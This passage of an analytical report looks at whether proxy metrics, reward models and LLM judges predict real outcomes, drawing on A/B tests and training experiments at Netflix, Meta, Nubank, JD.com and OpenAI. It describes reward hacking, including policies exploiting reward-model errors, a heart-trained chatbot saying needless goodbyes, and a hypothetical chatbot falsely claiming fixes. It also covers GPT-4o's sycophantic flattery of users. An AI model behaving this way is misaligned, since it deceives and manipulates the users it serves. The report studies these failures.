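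Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good versions is acceptable because Netflix could make up for them by running about 53% more experiments, and shorter tests could in principle let it run up to 300% more. The extra tests would help only if teams have enough good ideas to fill them.

The surrogate also had advantages that an offline score lacks. It was the same metric as the outcome, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Both figures came from the same customers, so they shared some of the same random variation.

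At Google, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system to find the best combination of three short-term metrics. They rate a metric by the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + N / V)

N is the noise variance in the new test and V is the variance of the metric's true effects. The best metric therefore depends on the size of the test, and a company that uses one proxy for all its tests will often use the wrong one. Suppose metric A has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome and N/V = 15, while metric B has a true correlation of 0.4 and N/V = 1. In this test, A has a quality of 0.20 and B has 0.28. In a test with 15 times as many users, the noise variance is 15 times smaller, so A has a quality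 of 0.57 and B has 0.39.

On held-out tests, the combination that adapts to test size had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for a fixed combination and 0.258 for the best single metric. The improvement is modest, and a correlation of 0.302 corresponds to only about 9% of the variation in true long-term effects. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that past and future tests come from the same population, and they caution that the method may work poorly where conditions change quickly.

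Netflix has used a similar approach. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a new proxy that combines several metrics. The team compared it with the old proxy on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests the new proxy would be used for, and estimated how much using each proxy would have improved the company's main long-term metric. The new proxy did better, and Netflix has since computed it for 257 tests.

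The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that a product change's short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that the early value of the long-term metric is often hard to beat as a surrogate. They also thought that published work makes such reversals seem more common than they are, because reversals make better stories. But they acknowledged that systematic evidence is scarce. Platforms tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so they know less about whether harmful changes would have stayed harmful.

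The known reversals often involve content quality, which is worrying for reward models trained on user reactions. Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from one group of users' feeds. That group was more active on most measures after a month but less active after two years. YouTube instead ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group. A team that relied on the first month's results would have made the wrong decision in both cases.

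The experts also generally agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind as those it came from, so one learned from notification tests could mislead a team that is changing a ranking algorithm. One participant described how a surrogate can stop predicting the outcome when a team tries to raise it directly. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that made more users active on day 7 also made more users active on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it could then no longer use the past experiments to predict activity on day 60.

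## Training experiments: does a better reward model produce a better model?

Training a chatbot on a reward model is a direct attempt to raise its score on a proxy. Researchers can test whether a better proxy leads to a better chatbot by training copies of one starting model with different reward models and measuring the results. Only the reward model differs between copies, so release dates and product changes can't confound the comparison, but each reward model provides only one data point.

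### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment in 2022 and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, then optimised a policy against the proxy alone. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

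They optimised the policy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n replies to each prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself never changes. In *reinforcement learning*, the training procedure adjusts the policy until it writes high-scoring replies on its own. To compare the two, they measured how far each had moved from the starting policy, using the *KL divergence*. This is zero if the new policy gives every reply the same probability as the old one, and it grows as the policy favours replies that used to be rare. For best-of-n it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

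best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the proxy's size.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, which are invented values. The gold score then peaks at d = α / (2β) = 2, which corresponds to about 147 replies per prompt.

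| Replies per prompt | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Generating 16 replies brings 90% of the possible gain, and generating 10,000 does worse than generating 16. For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at almost the same height, 1.01, but only at d = 4.06, which is a KL divergence of 16.4, compared with 4 for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning improves the policy more slowly per unit of KL divergence, and also over-optimises it more slowly. The relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods.

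The proxy score is still rising when the policy passes the peak, so a team has to measure something else to know when to stop.

In the same experiments, larger policies started out better and gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with the distance measured by KL divergence. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. A penalty can still help by keeping the policy from moving too far, but stopping training earlier would do the same.

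Later work extended the curve to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a newer training method that doesn't use a reward model to score the policy's replies during training. DPO takes pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits them with half the error of a quadratic curve. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's reply. Correcting for length, a feature that weaker models tend to exploit, did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Both this experiment and the earlier one used a language model in place of people, and people may disagree with it in ways that neither experiment could detect.

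### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied which low-compute tests of a reward model predict how good a policy trained with it will be, with people judging the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 12 metrics and covers 12 domains. Seven of the domains use 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous language models and pick the better one. The other five use questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems and short programs, with 32 replies to each question from the same model.

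The researchers then used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Llama wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-ranked reply with one drawn at random from the ranking, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a copy of Llama to prefer the top-ranked reply. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models and three models without this training. The voters didn't know which model had written which reply.

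| Reward model | Picks the correct answer, average of five subjects | Picks the correct program | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 68% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 44% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 74% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 54% | 1189 |
| *None (starting model)* | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 52% | 1176 |
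| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 59% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 58% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 49% | 1172 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which on the site's usual scale means it would win about 56% of votes against it. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored no better than the model they started from. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies, and the largest one came last.

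The best predictor was plain accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that the voter preferred. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no correlation with the result. This makes sense because DPO learns from individual pairs, so errors that would average out when ranking models end up in the training data.

The trained model's performance correlated more strongly with the reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories (up to 0.80) than with its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. They report a correlation of 0.77 for the benchmark overall.

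Among these reward models, scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. But Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that were popular, recent and high on RewardBench, so range restriction would have weakened the correlation in any case. The result is a good reason not to use RewardBench to choose among top-scoring reward models, but it doesn't show that RewardBench fails to distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

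Chatbot Arena supplied the new benchmark's preference data, most of the training prompts and the final votes, so the correlation might be lower for other users, such as a bank's customers. The two Athene reward models also came from a group that included four of the benchmark's authors. Blind voting protects the Arena scores from any resulting bias, but the benchmark could still favor reward models built by people with similar ideas about good data.

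The larger problem is that there were only nine reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also examined 74 combinations of metric and domain. If these were independent and had no real relationship to the outcome, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one reached 0.77 by luck. They overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but the highest correlation is probably still an overestimate. Such correlations can also depend heavily on one model. The correlation between the table's second column and the Arena scores falls from about 0.60 to 0.33 when Athene-RM-70B is removed.

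### Why equal accuracy can give unequal policies

A synthetic experiment can supply more comparisons and a known right answer. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. They optimised the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against each reward model by best-of-n and by PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

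The researchers wanted to predict *policy regret*, which is how much worse a policy does when trained on the proxy instead of the gold standard. In practice, they calculated the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered. For example, if a policy starts with a gold score of 2 and reaches 8 when trained on the gold standard but only 5 when trained on the proxy, the proxy delivered 3 of the 6 possible points, or half.

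Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy often produced policies with quite different regret.

Wen and colleagues explain this by comparing their results with the simplest possible kind of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, both normally distributed and unrelated. Let k be the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the proxy score. When optimisation raises the proxy score by one point, the gold score rises by k points on average. Wen and colleagues solved for the relation between k and accuracy numerically, but it simplifies to:

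accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√k) / π

A reward model with 75% accuracy therefore has k = 0.5, so half of any gain in its score is real. At 65% accuracy about a fifth of the gain is real, and at 90% about nine tenths. If all errors were like this, a team would only need to know the reward model's accuracy. More optimisation would never lower the gold score, because k is always positive, but it would raise the gold score by less than the reward model's score.

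In the experiment, gold scores hardly dropped with one gold standard, however hard the proxies were optimised. With another, optimising nearly every proxy clearly lowered the gold score, although the accuracies were similar. The proxies must therefore have had errors that were not random noise.

A rare but systematic error in a reward model can strongly affect which replies optimisation selects, even if it barely lowers accuracy on random pairs. Suppose that 1% of the bank chatbot's replies falsely claim to have fixed the customer's problem, and the reward model scores these above everything else. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a reply, so the flaw can lower accuracy by two percentage points at most. But the chance that a false claim is among the candidates, and is therefore selected, is 15% for best-of-16 and 63% for best-of-100. The effects differ because accuracy on random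 pairs mostly depends on how the reward model scores ordinary replies, while optimisation favours whichever replies score highest.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy starts equally likely to give a good reply or a bad one, and two reward models score the good reply higher, one by 2 points and the other by 0.2. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, at a strength of 1, the best policy under the first reward model gives the good reply 88% of the time (e² / (1 + e²)), and under the second only 55%. Yet both reward models are perfectly accurate, and best-of-n would pick the same reply with either. A team could fix this by multiplying the second model's scores by ten, but a single multiplier wouldn't work if the scores were bunched together on some prompts and spread out on others.

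### More replies to each prompt

It seems sensible to test reward models on more than two replies per prompt if optimisation picks the best of many. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy measured on two replies per prompt with accuracy measured on five, which gives ten pairs instead of one. With five replies, the rank correlation between accuracy and regret rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are small, but the correlations also varied less than half as much from one test set to another, so a team that can build only one test set is less likely to end up with one that predicts regret poorly.

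For a fixed total number of replies, collecting more replies per prompt was generally better than collecting more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But human comparisons cost more to collect than replies. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons instead, extra replies per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, and made little difference for PPO.

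The choice of replies to compare also matters. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contain a middling reply and a poor one, while those for PPO contain an excellent reply and a middling one. This is presumably because PPO changes the policy more, so the policy ends up choosing among good replies. A reward model can rank replies well without being calibrated, and calibration was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

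Best-of-n results for a single subject did not always carry over to PPO training either. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with regret on maths under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO training because they all change the same policy.

All ten reward models shared a starting model and a data set, and one of them always served as the gold standard. Reward models built by different companies probably differ more from each other, and from people, than these ten did.

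### Picking the top score without any training

Best-of-n shows that over-optimisation doesn't require training. Frick and colleagues measured this with real correct answers in place of a gold reward model. They had each reward model choose from 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 replies to each question, and checked how often its choice was correct. On MBPP-Plus, a set of short programming problems, many reward models' choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. Some of these models were inaccurate on code to begin with. InternLM2-7B preferred the correct program in only 44% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

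The same thing can happen when people use a benchmark to choose among programs written by a language model. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an AI agent write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA, keeping a new version only if it scored higher. The experiment did not train the language model. At first the score came from a benchmark of 12 synthetic cases. The agent ran 1,588 times and produced 236 programs for evaluation, but none of the last 49 runs led to an accepted improvement. Smith concluded that the agent had been optimising the wrong objective, because the benchmark did not track performance on real DNA closely enough.

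Within ten days of Smith's switch to real data, the search found a program that beat a standard tool. But Smith also rewrote the agent's instructions and restored diagnostic reports that the software had been deleting by mistake, so the benchmark may not have been the main cause of the earlier failure.

In the second search, however, the winning program's lead did not shrink on new data, even though it had also been chosen as the top scorer among dozens of candidates. It led the standard tool by 0.039 in average AUC on all 132 data sets, and by 0.040 on the 117 not used in the search. Picking the highest score is therefore safe enough when the benchmark is a fair sample of the real task. But the new data sets were scored in the same way as the old ones, so they could not have exposed a flaw in the scoring itself.

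Smith later compared the agent's cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test with sampling many programs from the same language model and keeping the best. Seven of ten versions of the cycle failed to beat sampling. On a separate test against real genomic DNA, the best programs from the two approaches scored within 0.002 of each other. If most of the progress comes from selection, the quality of the score used to select programs matters even more.

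### A benchmark for personal preferences

By 2026, benchmark designers were expected to show that their scores predict the quality of trained policies. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized RewardBench* that earlier attempts, including the one for RewardBench 2, tested this only indirectly, for example with general-purpose LLM judges. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of replies to real users' questions. Both replies in a pair are of good general quality, but only one covers what that user wanted. The best reward model chose correctly about 76% of the time in its best category.

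To test whether better reward models produce better policies, they used each of six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. An LLM judge then scored the replies against each user's list of wants. The table shows averages over three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
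| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The untrained policy scored 0.136. Best-of-16 sampling raised the score with every reward model, but PPO with two of them lowered it below this baseline. The PPO training used no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which may have contributed to the decline.

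The table doesn't support Ma and colleagues' claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. The least accurate reward model, which did little better than chance, produced the second-best results with both methods. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The correlations for the two older personalised benchmarks were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six reward models are too few to establish a difference between 0.14 and 0.37.

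Ma and colleagues also report a score of 0.92 out of 1 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The benchmark ranked the best reward model first. But with six models, any ranking with the best one first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order.

The narrow confidence intervals offered in support of the rankings, based on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject, show that each reward model's accuracy is well measured. They don't show how the correlation would change with different reward models, and it would change a lot. Removing InternLM2-1.8B alone raises the rank correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. This experiment can't show whether that model is a fluke or whether such exceptions are common.

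Training with the InternLM2-7B reward model produced a better policy than training with the larger InternLM2-20B in both this experiment and Frick and colleagues' experiment, even though the two used different policies, training methods and judges. This repeated result is better evidence about these two reward models than either correlation is about benchmarks.

### When users' goals shape their prompts

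All these tests assume that the preference data shows which replies are better. But the people who rate replies usually wrote the prompts as well, and what they want affects both the prompts and the ratings. A doctor may ask technical questions and also prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on the doctor's ratings can't easily distinguish whether technical answers are better for everyone who asks such questions or only for doctors.

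*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) measured the effect of this kind of confounding. It used a data set in which one group of raters wrote prompts asking for assistance and judged how helpful the replies were, while another wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the replies were. Other researchers had added artificial labels showing how each group might have judged the other's conversations, which made it possible to vary the rating criterion independently of the type of prompt.

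The parameter ρ is the share of training examples in which the rater's goal matches the type of prompt. The two always match at ρ = 1, as in the original data, and are unrelated at ρ = 0.5. Each reward model was given the rater's goal and trained on 30,000 examples. The "basic" model received the goal as an extra input. The "adjusted" model had separate outputs for the two goals and a training penalty that discouraged it from using the type of prompt as a clue to the goal.

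| ρ in training | Basic, goal matches prompt | Basic, link broken | Adjusted, goal matches prompt | Adjusted, link broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.9 | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the link gets stronger, accuracy rises on matching examples and falls towards chance on the others. A team that tests its reward model on more data from the same source would see only the matching columns and conclude that the most confounded data produced the best reward model.

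The adjusted model is better at every level of ρ except 1.0. At 1.0, the training data contain no one who wants harmless answers but asks an ordinary question, so no design can learn what such a person prefers. This is the same positivity problem that occurs in medicine. Making just 10% of the training examples mismatched raised the adjusted model's accuracy on the broken link from 53.5% to 58.9%, so it could be well worth showing some raters prompts that other people wrote.

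A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concerns two qualities of the reply itself, truthfulness and following instructions. Good replies usually have both. The more strongly the two are correlated, the fewer pairs have one reply that is more truthful and another that follows instructions better, and only those pairs show how much each quality counts. If the differences between replies are normally distributed, half of all pairs are of this kind at a correlation of zero, but only 14% at 0.9. Raising the correlation in the training data from zero to 0.9 reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8% on a test made up entirely of such pairs, but only from 69.3% to 67.6% on ordinary test pairs.

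Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not train any policies, so they did not measure the harm to a finished chatbot. But optimisation is likely to produce exactly the replies on which these reward models are weak. If instruction-following is easier to improve than truthfulness, a policy can raise its score by improving only instruction-following, and the correlation between the two that the reward model relied on disappears.

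### Votes in place of outcomes

Of these experiments, only the one by Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies, by voting for the reply they preferred. Such votes may not be enough. InternLM2-7B picked the wrong program more often than the right one, yet the policy trained with it was the third most popular. This is possible because most Arena prompts are not about code, but a company that wanted a coding assistant would have been misled by the votes.

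The style of a reply also affects votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human preferences predicted the scores slightly less well, while accuracy on correct answers predicted them as well as before. Neither the raw nor the adjusted score measures whether the bank's customers had to call back within seven days. To test that, the bank could train several chatbots with different reward models, assign customers to them at random and compare how many call back within a week.

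Such a study would also need many more reward models than anyone has used so far. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29, each with its own training run and its own group of customers. Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because of the cost. They used small policies, with at most 8 billion parameters, and caution that their results apply to one starting model and one training method, DPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies that the starting model wrote, so it gives the policy less opportunity to find a reward model's flaws than PPO does, which keeps scoring new replies as the policy changes. A reward model that looks safe under DPO may therefore still fail under more aggressive methods such as PPO.

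## Live product tests of reward models and automated judges

A company with a live product can check a reward model's scores against its own A/B test results. The fullest published account of such a check comes from Meta, where Han and colleagues tested their heart predictor on past versions of the chatbot, then trained new versions to score well on it.

### Ten past versions of Meta's chatbot

The predictor is a modified copy of Llama-3-8B, a small language model. On 5,000 conversations later than those in its training data, it had an AUC of 0.85. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with reply length, so training a chatbot on them was unlikely to make its replies much longer.

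Han and colleagues had ten past versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 user prompts to compare scores with live results. Meta had not trained any of these versions directly to earn hearts. Across the versions, the average score of the replies had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in Meta's A/B tests. Han and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable way to test a version's effect on hearts before release, although they would also test helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

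A correlation based on ten points is uncertain. The usual 95% interval comes from transforming r so that its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.95 and n = 10, z is 1.83 and its standard error is 0.38. Converting the ends of the 95% confidence interval back into correlations gives 0.80 to 0.99, which is high even at the lower end.

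But the calculation assumes the ten versions are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. Developers usually build each version from the data and training methods of the one before, so neighbouring versions share most of their strengths and faults. If the ten versions contain only as much information as five unrelated ones, the interval runs from 0.42 to nearly 1. A single large change could also produce most of the correlation. If Meta had made the chatbot's tone warmer after the fifth version, the last five would score higher and earn more hearts than the first five. The correlation would then be high even if the score couldn't rank the versions within either group.

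Han and colleagues also removed the numbers from their graph, so outsiders can't tell how large a rise in hearts goes with a given rise in the score.

### Training the chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three copies of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, with separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The copies differed only in how much weight hearts had in training. Meta assigned users to them at random, and the analysis covers a million prompts for each copy.

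| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts in training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score, offline | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in users' hearts, live | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The average heart score was 18% higher than the baseline for the moderate version and 33% higher for the aggressive one. Both increases fall within the 95% intervals for the live gains, which are 0.7% to 19% and 19% to 37%, so the score predicted the gains about as accurately as the test could measure them. If hearts were the goal, both versions would still be on the rising part of the over-optimisation curve.

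These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, although one person may have written many of them. In a million replies, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts and the moderate version about 1,097. If repeat users raised the variance by 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant, but the aggressive version's gain would still be significant if the variance were eight times as large.

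The score overstates how many hearts a version will earn, as the excess of hearts in its training data would suggest. The baseline's average score of 0.0221 implies hearts on 2.2% of replies, about 22 times the live rate.

Hearts rose as predicted, but the helpfulness score was 0.25 points lower for the aggressive version than for the baseline. The score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.25-point gap means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe the change as a 16% drop, but percentages mean little for a score with no natural zero. The score is also a proxy, and the study does not measure whether live users got less help.

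The aggressive version kept saying goodbye, which was the clearest sign of trouble. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because users often give one at the end of a conversation. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But the goodbyes can't explain most of the gain. The aggressive version used "bye" in about two more replies per hundred than the baseline did. If each of those replies was twice as likely to earn a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%, not the observed 28%. The rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed when they read the replies. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A filter for unnecessary goodbyes would therefore remove the most visible fault but leave most of what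 the training changed.

A team would release the aggressive version if it judged the three versions by hearts, but would keep the baseline if it used the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues prefer the moderate version as a compromise.

The observational regression that linked first-day hearts to second-week activity also covered thumbs ratings. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, compared with 8% for hearts. The same rise in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds.

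The aggressive version raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if first-day hearts did cause users to stay, an equal rise in them would increase the odds of staying by only 0.02%, according to the regression. Meta assigned users at random, so it could have compared retention between the three versions directly, but the published results cover only hearts.

### Eleven versions of a bank's support agent

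Gupta and colleagues make a similar claim for LLM judges at Nubank, based on an agent that helps customers who ask where their bank card is. The first version, V0, could only look up help articles and transfer the customer to a person. Over ten more versions, the team added a step-by-step routine, delivery tracking, detection of frustrated customers and the ability to order a replacement card.

LLM judges checked conversations for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a replacement or giving a wordy answer. Gupta and colleagues plotted each version's change in average failure rate since V0 against its change in live results. V8 and V10 had the largest reductions in failures, about 20 to 25 percentage points, and the largest gains in the transactional net promoter score, about 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. The self-service rate rose by 29 points over the project. Gupta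 and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They conclude that a team can rely on offline gains and run fewer live experiments.

Fewer failures could plausibly lead to happier customers, because the team used the failures that the judges found to decide what to fix next. V6 is also evidence that failures and satisfaction did not simply improve together over time. When the team compared variants using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the GPT-5 variant had lower failure rates on every criterion except conciseness and did better with customers. For the four criteria with published accuracy, the judges agreed with human analysts only 73% to 89% of the time, but such errors can largely average out when a team compares whole versions.

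The main problem is that the versions are cumulative. V10 contains most of what the team had added since V0, so its gain over V0 is the sum of many changes. Subtracting the same baseline from every version doesn't alter the correlation between them. But a team deciding whether to release V10 wants to know whether it is better than V9, and comparisons with V0 can be misleading about that, as these invented numbers show:

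| Version | Fall in failures since previous version | Rise in satisfaction since previous version | Total fall in failures since V0 | Total rise in satisfaction since V0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| V2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| V3 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| V4 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The total fall in failures and the total rise in satisfaction have a correlation of 0.97, but the changes from one version to the next have a correlation of exactly zero. A team with this record would know that its project was going well, but knowing how much failures fell in a new version would not help it predict how much satisfaction rose. Nubank could check for this by plotting the changes between consecutive versions, ideally measured by A/B testing each version against the previous one.

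The team also used the judges' scores to exclude unpromising versions before customers saw them. This would normally weaken the correlation by narrowing the range of scores, so it is unlikely to explain the strong correlation that Gupta and colleagues report. But it means the graph can't show how many good versions the judges rejected.

Satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because Nubank measures it separately for the agent and for human staff. Suppose the agent handles 100 customers, and 50 give good ratings, 20 neutral and 30 bad. Its net promoter score (the percentage of good ratings minus the percentage of bad ones) is 20. If a new version transfers to staff 20 frustrated customers who would have given bad ratings, the agent is left with 50 good ratings and 10 bad ones from 80 customers. Its score rises to 50, although it serves nobody better than before.

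Transfers to staff can't be the whole explanation at Nubank, because they lower the self-service rate and that rate went up. But the team added both frustration detection and card replacement, and card replacement could have raised self-service by more than frustration detection reduced it. Reporting satisfaction for all customers, including those transferred, would avoid the problem.

Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that a relation between failure rate and net promoter score learned on one agent would not hold for another. A debt management agent reduced failures by only 3.5 points but gained 40 points in net promoter score. An agent for questions about credit limits reduced two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points but gained only 4.5 points in net promoter score. Each agent had its own judges and criteria, so their failure rates may not be comparable.

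### A recommender whose reward rose without more clicks

In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a higher reward brought no detectable gain in engagement. They trained a language model to recommend products at the online retailer JD.com by generating product codes. The reward model was a ranking system that JD.com already used to predict clicks, with an AUC of about 0.76. The training method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each recommendation's reward with the average for other recommendations to the same user.

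Xu and colleagues combined GRPO with ordinary training on the products users had chosen. This raised the average click reward for the top ten recommendations by 21%, from 0.198 to 0.239. But the top ten included the user's next product only slightly more often (11.06% of cases, up from 11.01%), and the share of hallucinated products rose from 0.08% to 0.59%. In a live test from 1 to 15 March, product page views rose by 0.09%, time spent rose by 0.01% and click-through fell by 0.09%. None of these changes was statistically significant.

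A reward model that predicted clicks had forecast a large improvement, but the click-through rate did not detectably change. The policy may have learned to recommend products that the reward model overrated. A second ranking stage, which large shops usually apply to such recommendations, could also have hidden an improvement in the first stage.

The second method Xu and colleagues tried, AdaGRPO, uses the reward only for training examples where the policy ranked the right product outside its top third, while the reward model ranked that product in its top third and five unrelated products in its bottom tenth. For all other examples, the policy learns only from what the user chose.

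AdaGRPO had a slightly lower peak click reward than the first method, but it found the user's next product more often (11.63%) and hallucinated fewer products (0.27%). In its live test from 24 to 31 March, page views rose by 0.43%, click-through by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. Choosing between the two methods by reward alone would have favored the first, which had no detectable gain.

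Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests directly, because they ran in different weeks against different versions of the live system. A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that nothing changed. But the second test ran for about half as long and still detected gains of 0.2% to 0.4%, so if traffic was similar, the first would probably have detected gains of that size too.

The analysis that led to AdaGRPO is much weaker evidence for the method than the live test. Across all examples, reordering 50 candidates by reward moved the right product up by only 0.5 places on average. Among examples where the policy had ranked it outside the top third, it moved up by 11.4 places. Selection explains part of that gain, because these products started at an average position of 30 and even a random order would have moved them up by about 5 places. Adding the conditions on the reward model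 raised the gain to 23.2 places. But those conditions keep only examples where the reward model ranked the right product highly, and a random order selected in the same way would show a gain of about 22.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a bad release that had tested well. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

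According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

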